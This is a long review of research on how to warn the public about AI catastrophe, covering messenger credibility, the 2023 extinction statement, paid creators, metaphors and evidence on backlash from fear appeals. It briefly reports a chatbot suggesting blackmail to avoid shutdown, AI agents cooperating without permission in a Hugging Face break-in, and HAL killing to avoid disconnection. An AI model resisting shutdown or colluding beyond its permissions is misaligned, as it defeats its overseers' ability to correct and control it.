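### Company heads and political party

*Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 in which 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds. The post was randomly attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science personality. Participants rated how credible the post was, how much they feared AI, and how far they trusted AI and science. The description accompanies the raw data and gives no results. With about 106 people per source, a comparison of two sources could reliably detect only differences of about 0.38 standard deviations or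 more, which would be a large effect for changing only the named source.

No published experiment seems to have given Americans the same warning of catastrophe from a scientist, a company head, a politician, a religious leader and a campaigner. In Field's survey of AI professionals, each passage had a different author and a different argument, so the survey can't separate the author's effect from the argument's. Differences by party would be even harder to measure. If a messenger's effect differs between Republicans and Democrats by as much as its average size, detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the average effect.

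Existing findings suggest conflicting results for such an experiment. Warnings from company heads did not move conservatives in the focus groups, but Axios (2026) reported that Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

These findings are compatible if people who trust a company also trust it to keep its products safe. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI, though this correlation may have other causes. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, so the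 conservatives in the focus groups may simply have doubted the danger.

### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known attempt to combine different messengers is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar importance. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion and publicize that many experts took the most severe risks seriously.

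More than 350 people signed at first, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign.

It was unclear who was giving the 2023 warning about extinction risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had the headline "Top AI Scientists Warn", while The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* attributed the same statement to the people building the technology. The list of signatories put Amodei and Demis Hassabis under "AI Scientists", although both also run AI companies. Researchers could cheaply test whether the label matters by randomly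 assigning newcomers to one of the two headlines.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the sentence to 2,407 Americans on 2 and 3 June 2023 and estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. At Harvard in 2026, agreement with a similar item was already 93 percent before the talk, which left little room for it to rise, and 96 percent afterwards.

People can agree with the sentence and still think extinction is unlikely or worry little about AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was around 1 percent, though the median was 15 percent. Sixty-eight percent of people worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in daily life. The figure had been 71 percent in April, so a few days of headlines about eminent signatories hardly changed it, though many people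 had presumably not seen them.

Two YouGov polls from the same year also suggest that a list of famous names has little effect on concern. The first asked about an open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and others called for a pause in AI development, and then about AI ending humanity. The second left out the letter and reworded the question, and the results were almost identical, with 46 percent at least somewhat concerned. But YouGov didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and the other changes could have hidden an effect of the letter.

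For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. The most common reasons for disagreeing were that other problems mattered more, that AI wouldn't cause extinction and that it wasn't a threat yet. Distrust of the signatories was not among the themes. People may not have distrusted them, or may have judged the statement without thinking about who had signed it.

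Telling people that experts agree can persuade them. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two preregistered experiments that such messages increased support for beneficial uses of AI. But scientists don't agree about the risk of extinction from AI, so an honest message could say only that many of them take it seriously. A similar claim came last in the AI Impacts polls.

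### Recruiting online creators

In 2026 several groups worried about extinction turned to people who already had large audiences online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, some of whom usually covered climate change or romance novels. Participants had to devote 60 percent of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

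The main attraction of paying creators is reach. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow received 1.8 million.

Creators may also be more credible than the campaigners who pay them. Viewers have often watched them for years, and some creators reach people who rarely hear from AI researchers. The audience of Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, is about 70 percent women and includes many people from the African diaspora. But few creators are experts on AI, and viewers who notice the sponsorship may trust them less. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe that AI would kill everyone. His doubts make him hard to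 dismiss as a campaigner, but viewers who respect his judgement may also adopt them.

The figures in the Inquirer's account don't measure whether the videos changed anyone's beliefs, and no one seems to have published a study that does. View counts can be a poor guide to persuasion. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. The new title made people click, but it may not have made the argument more convincing.

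Researchers could pay a random half of a survey panel to watch a sponsored video, then question the whole panel a month later. But an effect worth paying for could be too small to detect. If 1.8 million different people watched a video and 1 percent of them became concerned about AI as a result, that would be 18,000 people. An experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of that size, such as a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

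## Comparisons with nuclear war, pandemics and science fiction

Warnings about AI catastrophe often include a comparison. The 2023 Statement put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other speakers compare AI with a new intelligent species, or have to explain how it differs from the robots in films. An analogy suggests to newcomers how alarmed to be, what causes the danger, who is to blame and what would stop it. *From tools to thieves* (2025) reports that people with little experience of AI often struggle to put their views of it into words. They may therefore rely heavily on the comparison a speaker gives them.

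Speakers can choose from many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, sorted 55 of them into five categories in his survey *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Making Science Public, *AI metaphor studies*, 2025). They include AI as a weapon, a companion and a labour substitute. Maas considers none of the terms he discusses strictly right or wrong, but he warns that the choice could determine the shape of AI policy (The Regulatory Review, *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*).

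### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on this question are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on one. Those who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and slow its spread, for example with a vaccine and better hygiene, while those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and kill or cage it.

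Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read a version that called crime a beast, and half read one that called it a virus. The statistics were identical. In the beast group, 74 percent of the suggestions for reducing crime were mainly about enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 percent in the virus group. The rest were mainly about social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

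Changing a single word in the first sentence had almost the same effect. But when people read a report that used neither "beast" nor "virus", those who had first thought of a synonym for "beast" gave the same answers as those who had thought of one for "virus". Apparently the word makes a difference only when it describes crime.

The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement in these experiments and in two later analyses:

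| Test | People | Beast | Virus | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, metaphor repeated in the report | 455 | 74% | 56% | +18 |
| 2011, one word, first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% | +17 |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% | +18 |
| 2011, choosing what to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| 2015, pooled data, one policy recoded | 876 | 34% | 30% | +4 |
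| 2015, choice of two policies | 521 | 61% | 53% | +8 |

The third and fourth rows are evidence of an order effect. The metaphor affected answers when it opened the report but made no detectable difference when it came last, just before the question. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. If so, a speaker's opening comparison matters more than a closing one. However, the two positions were tested in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to one or the other.

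### Did the result hold up?

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test on one Dutch and three American samples and found no effect of the metaphor in any sample. They added a version that called crime a "problem". In the largest sample, of 1,026 people, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 after the beast version, 1.09 after the virus version and 1.10 after the "problem" version. People in two of the samples also answered before reading, and in both samples reading about crime moved them towards enforcement whichever word they saw.

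In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated it at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated it at 37 in 2014. They therefore counted it as reform, and pooled part of Steen and colleagues' largest sample with a new one of their own. The effect returned in a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as age and politics, but the unadjusted gap was 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 6.

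In their other new experiment, they left out the disputed policy and offered only police patrols or education reform. They report a significant result (p = 0.039), but it comes from a test of whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. More than half could match even if the metaphor had no effect, provided patrols are popular and more people read the beast version. Comparing the two groups directly gives a difference of 7.6 points with a margin of error of about 8.5, so chance could explain the difference.

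Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, called their experiment on 115 people a successful replication. Their result was significant when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed reform and enforcement equally and tested for an effect in one direction only. It was no longer significant when they included those answers, as the original study had.

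The metaphor probably has some effect, but well below the original 18 points. The meta-analysis *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* also found a small effect in research on other subjects, with a correlation of 0.07 between attitude change and using a metaphor instead of literal language. That is about as large as the benefit of answering objections. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single, novel metaphor early on and the subject was familiar. AI catastrophe is unfamiliar to newcomers, so a speaker shouldn't count on the larger figure.

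Most tests of metaphors for AI have been about risks other than catastrophe. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews in which Americans heard AI compared with an amplifier, steroids or a rigged game, but all these comparisons were about bias. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned newcomers to hear AI catastrophe compared with nuclear war, a pandemic, a new species or a film, so the merits of those comparisons are mostly a matter of argument.

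### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison conveys the scale of the danger and fits the argument about competition well. AI Impacts uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how the best strategy for each of several well-meaning rivals can be risky for everyone. A government might likewise speed up AI work it considers dangerous because it expects another government to do the same.

Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can mislead a first-time listener. A warhead has no goals and someone has to launch it, so the obvious culprit is an enemy state, and the listener may conclude that their own country should build the most powerful AI first. That would not protect against loss of control, since the country's own AI could be the one that escapes. Nuclear weapons also have almost no civilian use, whereas AI can write software and help doctors, so people would lose far more by giving it up.

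The comparison with nuclear weapons suggests a treaty with inspections and limits on key materials. Advanced chips could be restricted like enriched uranium, because few companies can make them. A commenter on the AI Impacts list added that AI could make treaties easier to enforce, for example by spotting suspicious trucks in satellite images. But people can copy a finished AI model far more easily than a warhead. Making Science Public (2024) quotes the objection that "nuke-inspired regulation" wouldn't stop people from building powerful AI but would protect technology companies from competition. This is a good objection to licences that only large companies can afford, but a weaker one to limits on the largest companies.

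In one AI experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles, which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, though the drop in confidence is less certain because they answered different questions about testing before and after. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which would make sense if they had come to see AI as a weapon rather than as something that acts for itself. Nobody read a version of the packet without the nuclear comparison, so the effect of the comparison itself is unknown.

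### Pandemics

People can start a pandemic by accident, and it can cross borders before anyone understands it. The best time to act is early, before much harm is visible. A laboratory leak is an especially close parallel to AI, since well-meaning researchers may create something dangerous to study it and then fail to contain it.

The answers about a literal virus indicate which remedies might come to mind. For AI, the equivalents would be tracing incidents to their source, testing systems before release and teaching people to protect themselves. The laboratory version adds strict rules on containment. These measures are sensible, but most depend on society being able to learn from a first outbreak and recover. According to the extinction message, there may be no second chance. Unlike a virus, which can evolve resistance to a vaccine but can't foresee one, a capable AI system might plan around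 the defences it expects.

Most people who hear AI catastrophe compared to a pandemic lived through COVID-19. The comparison may lead them to expect something terrible but temporary, or remind them of arguments about lockdowns. These reactions could differ sharply between audiences, and nobody seems to have tested them with arguments about AI.

A speaker who mentions pandemics should make clear whether AI is like a pandemic or could help cause one. AI Impacts' "catastrophic tools" argument makes the second claim. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus does almost nothing about a system that resists shutdown.

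### A second intelligent species

Of the four comparisons, the one with animals that humans drove to extinction is closest to the argument that AI could escape human control, because the danger comes from AI's own abilities and goals. It also explains how AI could kill people without hating them, since humans wiped out many species just by taking over the places where they lived.

The AI Impacts list includes three objections to the claim that greater intelligence leads to dominance. Comparing AI to a species has further problems. Evolution shaped animals to survive and reproduce, but developers train AI on human writing and choose what to reward. A commenter on the list argued that today's models understand human motives quite well and probably will continue to. This makes them less alien than the comparison implies, although a system can understand what people want without wanting it. The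 comparison also makes it easy to imagine all AI systems on one side. OpenAI's agents did cooperate without permission in the Hugging Face incident, but systems built by rival companies might not.

Comparing AI to a rival species suggests that people should not create it until they know how to control it. But the same comparison can support the opposite conclusion. Maas's survey includes descriptions of AI as "mind children" and as the next stage of evolution, which make it sound natural, or even welcome, for AI to replace people.

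In the AI Impacts polls, the second-species argument did less well than arguments about human processes getting out of control. If that tentative ranking is right, newcomers may more easily accept comparisons with human rivalry or accidents, but these comparisons leave out the part of the argument about AI's own goals.

Describing AI in everyday human terms seems to affect people less than critics fear. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* randomly assigned 718 people to read texts that did or didn't use such terms, such as how models "think and make the decisions they do". When the researchers combined the results for texts on language models and recommendation systems, the wording had little or no effect on almost every measure, including worry about losing control. All of the texts were neutral explanations, so the result doesn't show that calling AI a rival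 species would have as little effect.

### Film robots

Some films come close to the real argument. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it, because it believes that being disconnected would endanger the mission. People who warn about AI expect it to avoid shutdown in pursuit of a goal, as HAL does. But film machines often hate people or suddenly become conscious, and many have a body that a hero can destroy. Someone brave enough to reach the off switch can then solve the problem. These stories also put the blame on the machine and leave out the company that built it.

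Newcomers may already hold some science-fiction ideas about AI. In a pilot survey by FrameWorks Institute, 250 people defined AI in their own words, and one of the four main themes in their answers was a sentient, autonomous being. A short definition of AI as something that finds patterns in data but has no awareness made people focus less on sentience. A speaker could likewise say early on that the danger doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

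Many people who work on AI think film imagery makes the subject harder to discuss seriously. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who blamed science fiction, the media and technology companies for stories that present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure. The scholars thought these stories distracted the public from what AI can currently do. The study collected informed opinions about audiences but didn't measure how any audience reacted.

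The experimental evidence gives less cause for concern. Bingaman and colleagues showed some participants pictures of menacing AIs from films, and showed others pictures of virtual assistants or personal robots, or no picture. The pictures made no detectable difference to support for developing, funding or banning AI. But the study predates ChatGPT, and support for a policy doesn't show whether someone finds a catastrophe plausible. A picture of a killer robot could convince someone that the whole subject is silly without changing their answer about funding.

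*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) surveyed people in several countries, including France, India and Japan, about weaponised AI, a subject that films have covered heavily. Respondents knew little about it but mostly supported regulating it. Film associations evidently don't prevent people from wanting rules, but a survey can't show whether the films increased or reduced their support.

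The 2026 focus groups bear more directly on the worry about dismissal, since participants brought up films themselves but still found the catastrophic part plausible. The script's admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood was one of several changes, but researchers could test the admission separately by including it for a random half of an audience. It might answer an objection for people already thinking of *The Terminator* but suggest that objection to others.

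## Do dire warnings provoke backlash? Evidence from climate and AI

AI campaigners worry that a warning of extinction could leave people less concerned than if they had heard nothing. Climate campaigners have had the same worry for longer, and researchers have tested it on far more people. Large climate experiments have found little backlash against frightening messages. There is less evidence on AI, but it also suggests little backlash, at least in what people believe.

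### Four responses that people call backlash

| Response | What a listener might think | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | "That's absurd, so the danger is probably small" | Belief in the danger falls below the control group's |
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not think about this" | More people stop reading, or skip the subject later |
| Distrust | "This person is a crank, or is selling something" | Trust in the messenger falls below the control group's |
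| Fatalism | "It's true, and nobody can stop it" | Belief holds or rises, but willingness to act falls |

A study that measures only one of these reactions can easily miss the others. A fatalist believes the warning, so a survey of belief would count them as persuaded. Someone who avoids the subject may quit the survey, and the people who remain will look more receptive than the original audience.

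Some disappointing results aren't backlash. A message that people ignore has failed, but it hasn't pushed anyone away. Extinction's low rank in a MaxDiff test doesn't show backlash either, nor do the lowered estimates in the first AI Impacts poll, because the people who lowered them had just read counterarguments.

The best evidence on whether AI warnings provoke disbelief comes from experiments with control groups. In a Zurich experiment, headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, and Scott Alexander's essays left readers more concerned than a placebo did. These are average effects, so a minority may still have become more skeptical. Most AI studies have also measured trust and fatalism poorly or not at all.

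### Death, doubling and distance

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages fail because people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and can't relate the danger to their own lives.

The argument about death rests on terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it.

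Evidence for the theory is mixed. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large average effect, with a correlation of 0.35. But *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a classic experiment in which writing about their own death strengthened Americans' preference for an essayist who praised the United States over one who criticised it. It found no such effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Supporters of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested too few people.

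Even if the effect is real, people can sometimes defend a worldview without rejecting a warning. Someone who already distrusts technology companies could defend that view by embracing the claim that those companies might kill everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded in mobilising the public, though it must have reminded viewers forcefully of death. They explain its success by saying that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima. But anyone under 38 in 1983 was born after the war, and if pictures are enough to overcome the fear of death, that fear can't be a very strong barrier.

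Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large something will get if it keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system's score doubles every six months, rising from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects the same gain of 3 every year will predict a score of 16 after five years, but ten doublings give 1,024. This mistake could make a story about rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. It matters less for catastrophe arguments that don't depend on speed.

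People tend to remember information better when it relates to them, which is called the self-reference effect. Trippenbach and colleagues use this effect to explain why people don't engage with the idea of an AI takeover, but the memory research doesn't support a claim that broad. The experiments with personal stories about satellites and science funding are better evidence that personal relevance can change opinions, though opinions shifted much more on satellites than on science funding.

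Misjudging growth or finding the danger remote would explain why a warning fails to worry a listener, but not why it would make them less worried than before. Only the argument about death predicts that backlash, and its evidence is the most disputed.

### What fear does in other campaigns

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by frightening them. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis of 248 samples with 27,372 people, Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals moved people in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and the messages worked better when they also described something people could do. But much of this research concerns health, where people can often reduce their own risk, for example by giving up smoking. Nobody can reduce their own risk from an AI catastrophe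 in this way, so fatalism may be a greater danger.

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from climate research. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting global warming. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, the researchers first measured the political attitudes, climate scepticism and just-world beliefs of 97 Berkeley undergraduates. Among those who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message with no solution increased scepticism, while one with a solution reduced it.

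In the second experiment, researchers tried to change people's belief in a just world. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes how 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences. Half had sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others had sentences saying that justice often wouldn't. They then answered questions about climate change, and the results again linked belief in a just world to doubt about climate change.

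An experiment with about 22 people in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, almost three times the average effect of fear appeals. Feinberg, Willer and two colleagues later called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people in total in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021).

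Larger tests of well-known climate messages have found much smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) first reports five replications of three highly cited strategies, which found limited evidence that they persuade. It then tests the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects also varied little by party, which is a reason to doubt that one message often persuades some groups and repels others. But the 2011 finding was about belief in a just world, which isn't the same as party, so this doesn't refute it.

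Evidence that fear helps can be just as unreliable. A 2018 study found that a frightening climate message made people see more risk and feel more willing to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the study in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, using the same materials and a similar sample. The main effects did not reappear, according to FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in a database of replications.

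Stronger wording may make little difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave some of its 10,527 participants a message that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Others read a version adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The two versions worked equally well. Both had larger effects on people less familiar with the message, including those with less trust in climate scientists, who might have seemed most likely to react against it.

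### Seventeen climate messages

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, measured action as well as opinion. In it, 31,324 Americans each received one of 17 climate messages or watched a video about tying knots. They could then take actions such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or donating money that the researchers provided.

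Feinberg and Willer helped to write the message closest to a dire warning. It described rising seas, stronger hurricanes and failing food supplies, and stressed that children, the elderly and the poor would suffer most. But it also said people could prevent this by acting together. The table compares this message with three others. Each figure is the difference from the control group in percentage points, and every figure in the last row could be due to chance.

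| Message | Public advocacy | Political advocacy | Financial advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action works and feels good | +10 | +6 | +6 |
| America's nature should stay pure and sacred | +8 | +5 | +6 |
| Climate change is dire and unfair, but people can prevent it | +6 | +4 | +4 |
| Americans share responsibility for past emissions | +2 | 0 | +2 |

None of the 17 messages clearly reduced any of the three kinds of advocacy. Most had little effect on Republicans, which is indifference rather than backlash. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), senior researcher Madalina Vlasceanu said she had long assumed campaigners needed to scare people, but that this "doesn't work" for collective action. The table suggests a milder conclusion, because the frightening message did worse than the hopeful one but better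 than the video about knots.

The study also provides a rare measure of avoidance, since participants could quit. About 89 percent of those who began the frightening message finished it, compared with 88 percent for the hopeful one and 80 percent for the knots video. These rates show no sign that fear drove people away, though participants were being paid to stay.

Many more people dropped out before finishing the questions about action. Only 61 percent of the control group finished them, compared with 74 percent of the group that read the frightening message, which could bias the comparison. The hopeful message and the one about purity still had clear effects under the most cautious correction, but others did not. After an adjustment for age, party and other characteristics, the frightening message's effect on political advocacy also shrank to about one point, which could be due to chance.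 The evidence that the frightening message did no harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped.

No group read about the threat without the solution, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a warning that offered no hope. Goldwert and colleagues' follow-up work suggests that the hopeful message worked mainly by convincing people that their actions could make a difference. A warning that convinced people their actions couldn't make a difference might well reduce action, even if they believed it. When the researchers contacted everyone again after two weeks, only a quarter replied, and no message had a detectable effect.

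The best message also depends on what a campaigner wants people to do. In an earlier global study that Goldwert and colleagues describe, messages that provoked negative emotions did the most to get people to share climate information on social media. Writing a letter to a future generation increased policy support the most, and nothing got people to do more of an effortful task that paid for tree planting. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), Vlasceanu recommended combining danger with hope when talking to people who are unsure about climate change, by mentioning consequences in their region, effects on their children and the usefulness of collective action.

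Goldwert and colleagues also found an order effect, though for the actions they asked people to take rather than for the arguments. They randomized the order of the actions, and engagement was 8.8 percentage points lower for an action on the eighth page than for one on the first. The decline was steeper for donations and letters, probably because tired people skip the hardest tasks.

### Commands that people said they wouldn't like

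People may also be poor judges of which messages would put them off. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to advertise local talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each user saw one randomly chosen advert, which either made a polite request or gave a command, with a picture of a flood, a protest or a diverse group of people.

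People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite request, but the commands got more clicks, especially "don't stand by idly" with a picture of a flood. People's judgments of messages, including those collected in the American ranking of AI messages and Engagious's dial tests, may therefore not predict which messages get them to act. An extinction message that people call uncompelling or off-putting may still move some of them to action.

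In *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), a London School of Economics news release, Shreedhar concluded that "Asking nicely backfires." The experiment shows only that asking nicely got fewer clicks than giving orders, and both approaches could have attracted people who would otherwise never have heard of the talk.

Click rates also can't measure backlash among people who didn't click, and nearly everyone didn't. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”* that even the best advert had a click rate of about 2 percent in the most responsive city and 1.5 percent in the other two. If it had annoyed one viewer in 20, it would have put off more than twice as many people as it attracted, and Extinction Rebellion couldn't have known from the clicks. In LSE's *Tell, don’t ask* (2026), Shreedhar acknowledged that clicking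 is very different from turning up.

The adverts varied the picture and the tone of the request, but not how bad the predicted future was. Flooding is also a familiar danger that people can photograph, yet Cardiff, which has a higher flood risk, responded least. Shreedhar suggested that people may not know about that risk or may not connect it with climate change. Newcomers to AI risk would have even more trouble connecting a picture of a data centre with human extinction.

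### Why people rejected the 2023 Statement

The most detailed evidence on why people reject an extinction message comes from Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey about the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. The researchers asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement and why, and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason. Some of the 342 gave several reasons, and others gave none that fitted a category.

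| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% | 2% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% | 1% |

Many people objected to the Statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others thought climate change was more urgent. Among people younger than the median age, 43 percent said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older people.

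Rethink Priorities suggested that comparing AI with other threats might provoke backlash, but cautioned that its data didn't show this. Someone can think nuclear war is worse and still become more worried about AI after reading the comparison. Researchers could test for backlash by randomly assigning people to read a warning about AI with or without the comparison, then asking how concerned they are about AI.

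Most of the reasons people gave were disbelief or disagreement about priorities. Very few dismissed the idea as science fiction, which should reassure speakers who avoid the subject because they fear it will sound that way. One comment, "It is inevitable whatever AI becomes", sounds fatalistic. The survey could hardly detect avoidance, because everyone in it had agreed to answer questions.

People who said that AI wasn't a threat yet often treated this as reason enough not to worry now. They may have assumed that there would be time to respond later, but few said so. Some of their evidence is now out of date. One person couldn't get Siri to take dictation reliably, and another thought AI was only rewriting information. Those who expected people to stay in control often said that AI does only what its programmers tell it to do, a claim that is hard to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face.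 Rethink Priorities didn't test whether correcting such beliefs would change anyone's mind.

The comments can't show that the Statement caused any disbelief. The commenters may have held the same views before they read it, and Rethink Priorities warned that commenters may not know the real reasons for their views.

### Did concern about losing control collapse?

If years of warnings had provoked backlash, concern might have fallen. According to the forum post about the British petition trial, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues report that it held steady at around 60 percent.

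Both accounts cite the Seismic Foundation, so the one written partly by the foundation's own staff is more credible. Even that account is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares a 2023 British government survey with the foundation's own 2025 survey of five countries. The 36 percent figure could also come from a different question. If 67 percent were "somewhat or very concerned" in one survey and 36 percent were "very concerned" in another, the figures could differ without anyone having changed their mind.

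Other surveys also make a collapse look unlikely. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* found that Americans worried more about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. TechSpot (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Both surveys measured general concern rather than fear of losing control. But the Seismic Foundation itself reported in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) that concern about AI was close to entering the mainstream. It probably would not have said so if one of the main concerns had just fallen by almost half.

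Even a reliable trend couldn't show what effect the warnings had. Suppose 60 percent of people were concerned in 2023, and over the next two years warnings raised that figure by 8 points while everyday experience with harmless chatbots lowered it by 12. A pollster would find that concern had fallen to 56 percent. Critics could blame the warnings, even though concern would have fallen to 48 percent without them.

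A rise in concern is just as hard to interpret, because campaigners tend to speak up when AI is in the news, when new products, job losses and incidents could worry people on their own. Changes in trust are also hard to interpret. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026. Warnings may have contributed to the fall, but so may the businesses' own behaviour, and the question didn't measure trust in the people giving the warnings.

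A campaign could get a better answer by running its adverts in 20 of 40 similar towns, chosen at random, and polling all 40 a month later. News about AI would reach both sets of towns, so a difference between them too large to be chance would be the effect of the adverts.

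## What an honest speaker should say first

The risk of backlash is a weak reason for a campaigner to hide a fear of extinction, but hiding it might still win more support. Suppose a speaker fears extinction most, but knows that environmental damage and job losses were each more effective at moving people to act in the British trial. She could begin with those harms or with extinction. People who share her fear disagree about which she should do.

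### The case for present harms

The technology founder whose forum post described the British trial wants the public to force governments to regulate AI. Companies can lobby against a law before it is drafted, during drafting and after it passes. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between the industry and British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025. The founder argues that lobbying works best when few voters are watching, so campaigners should start with harms that already make voters angry.

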